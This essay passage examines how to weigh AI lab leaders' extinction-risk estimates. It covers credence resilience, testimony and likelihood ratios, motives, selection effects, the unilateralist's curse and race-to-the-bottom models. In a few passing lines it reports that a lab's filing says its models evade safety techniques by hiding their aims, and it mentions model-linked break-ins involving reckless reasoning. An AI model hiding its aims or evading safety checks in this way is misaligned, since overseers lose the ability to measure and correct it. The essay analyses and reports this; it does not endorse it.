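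Pinker observes that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028, and links to a betting market. The comparison makes the figure look absurd only to readers who accept odds on an election that will happen once. He also mocks the scenario for naming 2027, "about six weeks from now", as its authors' most likely year. This can mislead, because in the passage he quotes from the scenario, most people die in mid-2030.

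According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire on the exchange, Pinker called Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points". The phrase is unfair in one respect, because Alexander's "between one in five and one in three" has no decimal point and claims little precision.

### Borrowed authority

Several critics made a related complaint in the week after Hubinger's post. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that when an expert states one, the number is backed by the expert's reputation rather than by data. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) accepts that probabilities can help technical people compare and update their beliefs. But he writes that most of the public will hear "10%" from the head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate like an epidemiologist's. Epidemiologists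 can compare earlier outbreaks, but Hubinger finished university in 2019 and has no past AI-caused extinctions to compare.

In *The contagion of fear*, the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) is more concerned with fear. He admits that as a student he told a room full of people writing term papers that a virus was spreading through their computers. They panicked, switched off their machines and lost their work, and some refused to believe him when he said it was a prank. He argues that the public trusts experts, who must produce evidence to match their claims, and that once enough experts are frightened, the number of frightened experts "becomes its own kind of evidence". He slightly misreports the exchange he is criticising, saying that Coxon gave the 10% figure and Hubinger agreed with it.

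Gold would be content if people at AI companies raised the alarm without a figure, but Cantrill probably would not, since he objects to the claim itself. A warning in words alone can be even vaguer than a p(doom), so it would be better for a speaker to keep the number and say where it came from. Hubinger partly did this with the words "I personally think", but he could easily have added that no model or data set produced the figure.

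Harford doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He recalls planners at a large computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s. They may have been right about the total, but they never asked whether customers would want that power in mainframes, which the company made, or in laptops and games consoles. Someone who knew that p(doom) was 10% would not know from that alone whether to guard against engineered viruses or a slow loss of control.

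### Two kinds of 10%

The critics are right that a 10% based on a thousand trials differs from a 10% that means "I can't rule it out". But someone who has to decide now, with no chance to learn more, should make the same bet on either number.

Two equal credences can differ in resilience, which is how little a credence changes when new evidence arrives. Suppose an engineer has tested one machine 1,000 times and seen it fail 100 times. A second machine is new, and the engineer judges that it has a 10% chance of failing. That judgement deserves about as much weight as one failure in ten tests. If a belief has the weight of *a* failures in *n* tests, and the machine then fails *k* times in *m* further tests, a standard rule gives the new estimate as (*a* + *k*) ÷ (*n* + *m*).

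| | Tested machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure now | 10% | 10% |
| After one more test, which it fails | 10.1% | 18.2% |
| After ten more tests without a failure | 9.9% | 5% |

Resilience also determines how much further research is worth. Suppose each machine earns $5 million if it works and does $95 million of damage if it fails. At a 10% chance of failure, using either one loses $5 million on average, so the owner should use neither. More tests of the first machine would almost certainly not change that decision. But suppose the 10% for the new machine reflects a 10% chance that its design is fatally flawed and a 90% chance that it always works. If a safe test could reveal which, the owner would use the machine nine times in ten and gain an average of $4.5 million. It would therefore be worth delaying use of the machine and paying up to that much for the test.

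Researchers can't safely test whether AI would cause extinction, so they can only gather indirect evidence, such as whether they can detect a model that hides its aims. If no research could provide evidence about the risk, a fragile 10% estimate would be no more useful than a firm one.

Some philosophers think a belief with this little evidence behind it should be represented by a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence, rather than a single number. If someone's range is 1% to 30%, a precaution worth taking at any risk above 0.5% is clearly justified, but the range doesn't settle whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile only above 10%.

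The main objection to using a range is that people must still choose. Someone who rejects the second precaution acts as though the risk were below 10%, whatever range they state. A very wide range can also be useless, because someone who rules out no probability from 0% to 100% may be unable to learn from evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a paper by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser that separates three aspects of confidence: how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information would change the estimate (its resilience). Narayanan and Kapoor say AI forecasts do badly on the first two. But a forecaster can still sensibly hold a weakly supported estimate of 10% if they expect to revise it.

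The mathematician Timothy Gowers has acted in this spirit without settling on a number. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and that he is "far too uncertain" to argue for any position. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This argument requires an estimate of what the work would achieve, but not of the total risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask where the 0.1% comes from, which is a fair question because a cut of one in a billion would save about eight lives.

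### What the leaders' words support

Almost everything the lab leaders have said suggests that their beliefs are fragile and imprecise. Legg, Mann and at first Amodei gave ranges, Musk hedged his answer, and Hassabis called for careful research, which a person with a fragile belief should want. Harford reports that Hinton, who runs no lab, said in his BBC interview that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. None of them claimed to have a record of trials or a tested theory.

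A fragile belief should change as new evidence arrives, but these leaders' public estimates have hardly moved. Amodei's and Musk's later figures stayed within their original ranges, while AI improved faster than most forecasters had expected. Good and bad news may have cancelled out, or the two men may have been repeating a familiar figure instead of making a new estimate.

Mann's range went down to zero, so his answer could amount to "I can't rule it out", which would be true even of a one-in-a-thousand risk. But Amodei's range started at 10% and Hubinger's post said "more than", so both were ruling out the low figures that the superforecasters and the AI forecasters give for similar outcomes. That part of their claim most needs evidence. An interviewer could ask them what discovery would bring the number down to 1%, since anyone this unsure of a 10% estimate should be able to name one.

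## What a builder's statement adds as evidence

A listener who can't check the reasoning behind a leader's 10% estimate can still learn something from the statement itself. People often rely on testimony this way, as when a mechanic tells them their brakes are failing. How much the statement should change the listener's view depends on the speaker's competence (what they are in a position to know) and sincerity (whether they would say the same thing if it were false).

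The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives an example of competence. Someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a voice describe the make and colour of each passing car. They have some reason to believe the voice, but they lose that reason when they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded.

### What an insider can see

People inside a lab can see internal test results, how well the alignment work is going, and unreleased models. Axios gave their access to those models as a reason to take their warnings seriously. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is better testimony than his 10% estimate, because he leads the alignment work and would know if there were a plan.

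Anthropic made some similar disclosures in October 2026 in its S-1, the filing for its share sale. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models now get around some safety techniques more easily, for example by hiding their aims, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

Judging whether this could lead to extinction takes other kinds of knowledge. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that virologists are the people to ask whether anyone could make a virus that kills everyone. Whether AI systems could dominate humanity depends partly on how societies resist domination and how easily people could cut off the machines' energy and components. Benthall supports regulating AI, but doubts that AI researchers have established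 the facts on any of these questions. A defender of the insiders can reply that virologists know what today's scientists could make, not what a superintelligence could. That is fair, but it only shows that outsiders don't know either.

Outside experts can also interpret the same events differently. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, asked Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, about the break-ins of 2026. Dinaburg called them mostly security incidents and thought better security practices might be the more attainable place to start, though he admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Anthropic had the best view of what its models had done, but it too found the incidents hard to interpret and changed its account of them. In July it described three incidents as failures of operations more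 than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the evidence inside the labs is alarming, which is odds of 1 to 9. A leader then gives a warning. The listener should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(warning | evidence is alarming) ÷ P(warning | evidence is not alarming)

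Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the evidence is alarming. If the leader is twice as likely to give the warning when the evidence is alarming as when it isn't, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. If the leader would give the same warning either way, the listener should stay at 10%.

| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the evidence is alarming | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | The listener's 10% becomes |
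|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns whatever the evidence | 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |
| Warns more readily when alarmed | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| Reluctant to warn at all | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |

The reluctant speaker is the most informative, despite being the least likely to speak up when there is something to fear.

These percentages are the listener's credence that the inside evidence is alarming, not their p(doom). If the listener puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% when the evidence is alarming and 5% when it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 2 raises their p(doom) only from 8.5% to about 11%. By comparison, a listener who starts with a p(doom) of 1% and adopts Hubinger's 10% is treating his post as 11 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not.

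A listener who treats a leader's warning as evidence can't consistently ignore the same leader's silence. If the speaker in the middle row says nothing, the listener's estimate should fall from 10% to about 4%.

Repeated warnings add little evidence. Amodei's 25% in 2025 was within the range he had given in 2023, so people who knew his earlier answer had little reason to change their minds. A change of tone is more informative. Altman said in late 2023 that he did not think everyone was going to go extinct, but Axios reported that, days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders said AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase.

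### Ten leaders are not ten witnesses

If ten leaders gave independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 2^10, or 1,024, and the listener's 10% estimate would rise to more than 99%. But lab leaders' warnings are not independent, and Goldman shows how much this matters.

He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing the guru's opinion from a hundred followers is no better than hearing it once. In general, if X and Y both assert a claim H, the combined ratio is:

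[P(X asserts H | H) ÷ P(X asserts H | not H)] × [P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H) ÷ P(Y agrees | X asserts H, but not H)]

Y adds evidence only if the second fraction is above 1, meaning Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Someone who would agree with X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right, adds nothing, even though they sometimes disagree. If the first leader has a ratio of 2 and each of the other nine contributes only 1.1, the ten together raise the listener's probability from 10% to about 34%.

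The leaders share a social circle. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei, Clark and Mann worked there before founding Anthropic. The leaders also share sources. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, notes that people had voiced these warnings for years, most notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

But rival labs train different models and run their own tests, so their leaders' views are more independent on some claims than on others. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each found their own models hiding their aims, a listener would have something close to three separate observations. The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone rests on an argument, which all three leaders could have taken from the same few books. Goldman allows that a person who agrees with someone else's argument after testing it against objections adds some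 evidence. It therefore matters which leaders tried to refute the argument before they accepted it.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who chose the guru carefully may be an exception. That follower's agreement is some evidence that the guru is reliable, although it should count for less than an independent opinion.

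### The motives critics allege

To estimate the likelihood ratio, a listener has to consider why a leader might give a warning even if the evidence were not alarming. The most common suggestion is advertising, and Serazio (2026) makes the most careful case for it in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio, a media scholar at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real, but argues that warnings from people like Coxon and Amodei are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Serazio argues that companies worth so much need to be selling an extraordinarily powerful technology, and few things sound more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, claims more bluntly that predictions of disaster generate press coverage and impress investors.

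The timing of the companies' warnings is convenient for them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) reported in June that both companies had, within a fortnight, called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic presented its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI.

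Some analysts agree that the warnings help. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, interviewed several people in the week Coxon resigned. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the danger would increase demand, because companies and governments that fear powerful AI will have to buy AI to defend themselves. He also thought the attention was just what a company wants when presenting itself to investors. But Naveen Sarma of the ratings agency S&P said the end of civilisation didn't really come up in meetings. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared that the warnings would backfire by prompting the White House to take a share of the company. These are a few people's opinions, not measurements of how the warnings affected Anthropic's value.

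Serazio's phrase "intentional or not" also limits what the argument can show about sincerity. A dentist who warns a patient about gum disease stands to earn money from the treatment, so the patient needs to know whether the dentist would say the same to someone with healthy gums. An unintended benefit can still affect what the public hears, because a company has less reason to discourage staff from giving warnings that help it.

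*AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (凤凰网, 2026) recounts, in Chinese, a discussion among editors at the technology site TechCrunch. Kirsten Korosec argued that AI companies' disclosures might be an unplanned way of showing off. Her colleague Sean O'Kane answered that the recent break-ins did not look like polished publicity, and suggested to him that the companies had not fully understood how their own models behave.

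Critics also suspect the companies of wanting regulation that would burden their rivals. Yann LeCun has made this accusation for years, though he has his own interest as the founder of a competing lab. Regulation could plausibly have this effect. If a law required $50 million of testing for each new model, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of its revenue to test one model, while a company with $100 million would spend 50%.

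The companies' behaviour only partly fits this theory. OpenAI and Google opposed a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. In its S-1, Anthropic listed "political backlash" and disproportionate regulation among the possible consequences of its safety positions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). A company could still hope that new rules would hurt its rivals more. But the theory explains why a chief executive would call for regulation much better than it explains why an employee would publicly admit that the company has no plan.

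Others, including Richard Seymour in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), think the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Marx considers the companies' effect on the environment a greater threat than rogue AI. The warnings may have this effect on the public even if every speaker is sincere and the danger is real. But distraction is a less convincing explanation of why leaders give them. A company that wanted people to forget about its electricity use could talk about curing cancer instead, without prompting calls to ban its products.

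Ball offers an explanation that requires no deceit. He argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding, and that the industry now seems to believe it. If so, someone who is certain that their work is powerful enough to end the world may sincerely give the same warning whatever the tests show, and the likelihood ratio would still be close to 1.

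### Signs that the speakers mean it

Goldman describes a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, since interests can distort a sincere expert's judgement. An unfavourable report funded by a drug company would be unusually convincing, because the bias would favour the drug. A lab's warning would be convincing for the same reason if it clearly hurt the lab.

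Some evidence suggests that warnings go against the speaker's interests. Hall said no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's post, and Coxon gave up a job. Warnings may put off recruits as well as customers, but they could also attract people who want to work on safety, so their overall effect on hiring is hard to judge.

Several founders also voiced these fears before they had an AI company to promote. Musk was warning about AI in 2014, before he helped found OpenAI and nine years before he founded xAI. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Benthall, who is sceptical about the claims, accepts that such concerns helped motivate many of the labs' founders. The leaders look more sincere because they can't have invented the fear for a share sale in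 2026. But their warnings are also less informative, because an opinion formed in 2015 can't have come from what the labs have learned since.

Most heads of older technology companies have dismissed fears about AI. If talk of extinction sold AI, they should have joined in. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, called talk of extinction "complete nonsense" in September 2026, according to Direct Message News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'* (2026).

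This comparison counts against a simple version of the advertising theory, but not every version. Nvidia and Amazon were already selling profitable products, while a young lab has to persuade investors to pay for a future one. The older companies also have reasons to reassure people, since fear could lead to laws that reduce their sales.

Coxon's evidence is more direct. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard them express fear in private. If the warnings were mostly advertising, their private remarks should be calmer than their public ones. Axios reported that dozens of people at the labs had sounded increasingly worried in conversations over several months. But Coxon is only one witness, and readers can't check what he heard. People speaking to journalists may also have a message to promote.

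Anthropic also passed Azeem Azhar's test of honesty by disclosing the risk to investors in its S-1. Nolan reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people at the company shared the concern. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages, though many of the risks Anthropic listed were ordinary ones, such as losing staff.

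Passing this test is weak evidence of sincerity. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its S-1, so the company's lawyers would probably have included extinction even if nobody there believed in it. Leaving it out would have been much stronger evidence of insincerity.

### Reasons to play the danger down

Leaders also have motives to understate the risk, because a frightening figure can alarm customers, regulators and insurers. Nolan notes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company understated the risk in its filing, mentioning existential risk only briefly to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

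Some leaders also moderate their tone on principle. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei urged people to avoid "doomerism", which he defined partly as thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. Employees may feel less free to speak than he does. Ball recalls that Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers.

If these pressures are strong, a public warning is closer to the bottom row of the earlier table than to the top. However, a leader might gain from saying that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous but lose from saying that their own company can't control it. Hubinger's sentence about the missing plan is the second kind of statement, and none of the alleged motives explains it well.

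### Who is left to ask

Even if every speaker is honest, the people who work at AI labs are not a random sample of those who have thought about the risk. Suppose 100 researchers are qualified to work there, and 25 put the risk at 1%, 25 at 5%, 25 at 20% and 25 at 50%. Their average estimate is 19%. Everyone in the two lower groups takes a job at a lab, but 10 of those who said 20% and 20 of those who said 50% refuse or resign. The average estimate among the 70 who remain is 10%, although nobody has changed their mind.

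Selection can also raise the estimates. Someone who thinks AI will never be very powerful has little reason to join a company trying to build superintelligence, and Anthropic particularly attracts people who worry about safety. Lab leaders' figures are mostly higher than the 5% median among AI researchers in 2023, so selection has not obviously made them too low.

It probably has a stronger effect on what people think of their own influence. A researcher who puts the risk at 25% may stay if they believe their work lowers it, and leave if they don't. Leaders who keep building may therefore still believe their own figures. It also means that people at a lab are a poor source of unbiased opinion on whether working there helps. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, as saying that commercial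 pressure was part of the reason for carrying on.

Selection also determines which employees the public hears from. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and each has a 1% chance of publicly predicting disaster even when the evidence is not alarming. At least one of them almost certainly will, so a listener would learn almost nothing from a single dramatic post. Twenty posts would be more informative, since only about ten would be expected. Hubinger's post is stronger evidence than a random employee's because few people hold a job like his, and a listener could have identified him as a relevant witness before he spoke.

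### When the most optimistic builder decides

Selection matters even more when any one of several actors can proceed without the others. Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous AI system. All of them want what is best for humanity and agree that the system is worth building only if the risk of catastrophe is below 5%, but they estimate that risk at 2%, 8%, 15%, 25% and 40%. Four decline, but the company that estimated 2% goes ahead, and everyone in the world bears the risk. Whether the system gets built depends only on the lowest estimate, not on the average of 18%.

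Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, introduces it with the winner's curse in auctions, which it resembles. The winning bidder may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

In their model, each actor estimates a project's true value with a random error. If the true value is −1, meaning the project does harm, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the project is good. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake grows quickly with the number of actors.

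| Actors able to proceed | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

Nobody in the model is selfish, and the actors are as likely to underestimate the project's value as to overestimate it. The harm arises because the actor with the highest estimate decides whether the project goes ahead. The same thing can happen when an agreement needs everyone's consent. If five companies consider a voluntary pause, the one most optimistic about AI can block it by refusing.

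Actors who understand the problem can correct for it. The company that estimated 2% should ask what it would believe if it knew that the other four had all found the risk too high, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when good and bad projects are equally common and estimates are as noisy as in the example above, each of two actors should proceed only if it estimates the project's value at 0.54 or more. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also stresses that the curse is not a flaw of collective action that affects all agents alike.

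The actors could also agree to follow a majority vote, which the optimistic company in the example would lose four to one. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year.

The main objection is that, historically, acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little more defiance was useful. Neither reply shows that following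 the group would have been better on the whole. But leaking a document risks much less than building a technology that might kill everyone.

The model needs care when applied to AI labs. It concerns a project's value, not only its risk, so a leader with a p(doom) of 25% can still be the most optimistic about building AI. It also assumes a project has the same value whoever carries it out. Lab leaders often deny this, believing the world will be safer if their own company builds AI first. If several leaders each believe their own company is the safest, at most one of them is right, and each has a reason to proceed even after hearing the others' doubts.

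Bostrom and colleagues also warn against limiting a vote to those who are able to act. Such a vote could leave out people who might once have acted but gave up the means because they thought acting was a bad idea. An interviewer who asks only lab leaders for their p(doom) leaves out the same kind of people.

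## Does continuing to build contradict the figure?

A chief executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% may believe the figure, care about the danger, and still keep training more powerful models if other companies would do so anyway. Many listeners conclude that such an executive either doesn't believe the figure or is reckless, because they assume that anyone who believed it and cared would stop. That assumption is fair when the danger would disappear if one person stopped creating it. Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of forest in the path of a wildfire so that the wildfire runs out of fuel. This doesn't suggest that they doubt the wildfire is dangerous, although they may misjudge the wind and make things worse.

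### The builders' argument

Lab leaders often defend their work with an argument of this kind. It has four premises:

1. If this company stopped, others would build much the same systems at much the same time. This claim is called replaceability.
2. The total risk is lower with the company taking part than it would be without it.
3. The benefits of advanced AI are large.
4. The people who run the company have no better way of lowering the risk.

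Someone who accepts all four can believe the 20% figure and keep building without contradicting themselves. They might still have no right to impose that risk on everyone else, but that moral objection wouldn't show that they disbelieve the figure.

Replaceability alone shows only that stopping would achieve nothing, so the reason to build has to come from the claim about total risk. The last premise matters because founders have options besides building AI or doing nothing. If building lowers the risk from 22% to 20%, but campaigning for a treaty would lower it to 19%, the founders should campaign.

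Amodei has said most of this himself. In September 2026 he wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In November he said that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they thought a company that made the right choices could make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

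Amodei says less about the alternatives to running a lab, but part of his case for slowing down applies to them. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because trying to solve alignment with the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, safety researchers need access to the most capable models. But they may not need to work for a company that builds them, since Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

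### The race to the top

Amodei calls his way of lowering the total risk a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its responsible practices attract people its rivals also want to hire. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He denies that the phrase means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

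He also admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether the company should take part depends on which effect is larger.

| What the company does | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Abstains while others build | 22% |
| Takes part, and its good influence is the larger effect | 20% |
| Takes part, and mainly accelerates the field | 24% |

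Whether a leader has a reason to keep building depends on how building changes the risk, not on how high the stated probability is. In an invented example, a leader who puts the risk at 20% has a reason to build if not building would raise it to 22%. A leader who says 1% has a reason to stop if stopping would lower the risk to 0.5%.

The direction of a small difference is easy to get wrong. Suppose Anthropic believes that its influence removes 5 percentage points of risk and its speed adds 3, for a net reduction of 2. If its influence actually removes only half as much, taking part raises the risk by half a point. People can sometimes judge a difference well without knowing the total, but Anthropic's case depends on how much it changes its rivals' speed and habits, and nobody has measured either precisely.

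The argument can also justify taking part without justifying leading. Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't in front, though less powerfully. Suppose a company in second place removes 3 points of risk through its example and adds 1 through its speed, while in first place it would remove 4 and add 3. If the total risk would be 22% without the company, it would be 20% with the company second and 21% with it first. The company should then take part but stay in second place.

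Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, encourages others to do the same, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". If every company copied standards that were too low for superintelligence, the acceleration would still have happened and the world would have gained little in return. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence makes this objection hard to dismiss. Amodei's best reply is that the standards can rise, particularly if companies slow down enough to improve them.

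Amodei also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is less demanding than it may seem, because a person can think that safe AI is possible and also that people will probably fail to build it. The builders' argument instead requires the company to promise to stop if it comes to believe that its participation raises the total risk. That could happen even if someone working more slowly could build AI safely.

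### When every company reasons this way

So far the example has treated the other companies' decisions as fixed. Suppose the risk would be 5% if no company built and 10% if just one did.

| | Others build | Others abstain |
|---|---|---|
| This company builds | 20% | 10% |
| This company abstains | 22% | 5% |

A company that expects the others to build is right to prefer the 20% risk if it joins them to the 22% risk if it doesn't. But if they all reason this way, they all build, and the risk is four times the 5% it would have been if they had all abstained. Every company would prefer the 5%, and each has reasoned correctly from what it expects the others to do. If there is a mistake, it is in treating the others' decisions as fixed, when every company is making the same assumption about the rest.

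In this example, a company that cares only about the risk should abstain if it thinks there is more than about a 29% chance that the others will too. If *q* is the chance that the others abstain, the expected risk is 20 − 10*q* percent if the company builds and 22 − 17*q* percent if it doesn't. The two are equal when *q* is 2/7. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side is willing to cooperate if it has enough assurance that the others will.

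Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for a harsher game than an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building whatever the others do. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the companies value winning enough. Suppose a company values winning as much as avoiding 6 percentage points of risk. It would then consider building alone equivalent to a 4% risk, which is better than the 5% risk from abstaining, so it would build even if it knew that its rivals had stopped. The companies would therefore need someone to enforce an agreement to stop, whereas trust would be enough in an assurance game.

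Anthropic once had a policy that went against the builders' argument. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy specified the safety and security measures each level of capability would require, and committed the company to pausing. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in the third version, which it released on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026). According to the new policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, if one developer paused while others moved forward, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

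This applies the comparison between 22% and 20% to company policy. It is reasonable if rivals will act the same way whatever the company does. But a public pledge to stop gives rivals a reason to think they wouldn't be stopping alone, and withdrawing it makes it harder for any of them to reach the 29%. A company could keep some of that effect by promising to stop if its rivals do. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

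### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows mathematically how competition can lead teams that all fear a disaster to cut their precautions. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

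A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the equilibrium is fairly easy to find. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team wins 1 time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

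*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give the following risks.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
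|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking a risk. The effect reverses when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble and the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a related result, that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

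In the model, enmity always makes things worse. Lab leaders who believe that a rival or an authoritarian state must not win have high enmity (*e*), so they have a strong reason to cut safety even though they dread a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects.

"Racing to the Precipice" finds, surprisingly, that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's progress. A team that sees a rival just behind it knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. It has less reason to take that risk if it can't see how close its rivals are.

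Every team in this model recognizes the risk and cares about it. Five bitter rivals with no information know they are running a 60% chance of disaster, but each would be worse off if it alone became more careful. So a company that keeps building despite a high stated risk isn't necessarily insincere or reckless. But the model gives a company little reason to join the race. Under the same conditions, adding a fifth team raises the risk from 50% to 60%, and the model has no race to the top because each team's precautions make only its own AI safer.

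### Whether fear can stop a race

The teams in that model choose once and never respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. The firms care only about their profits. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

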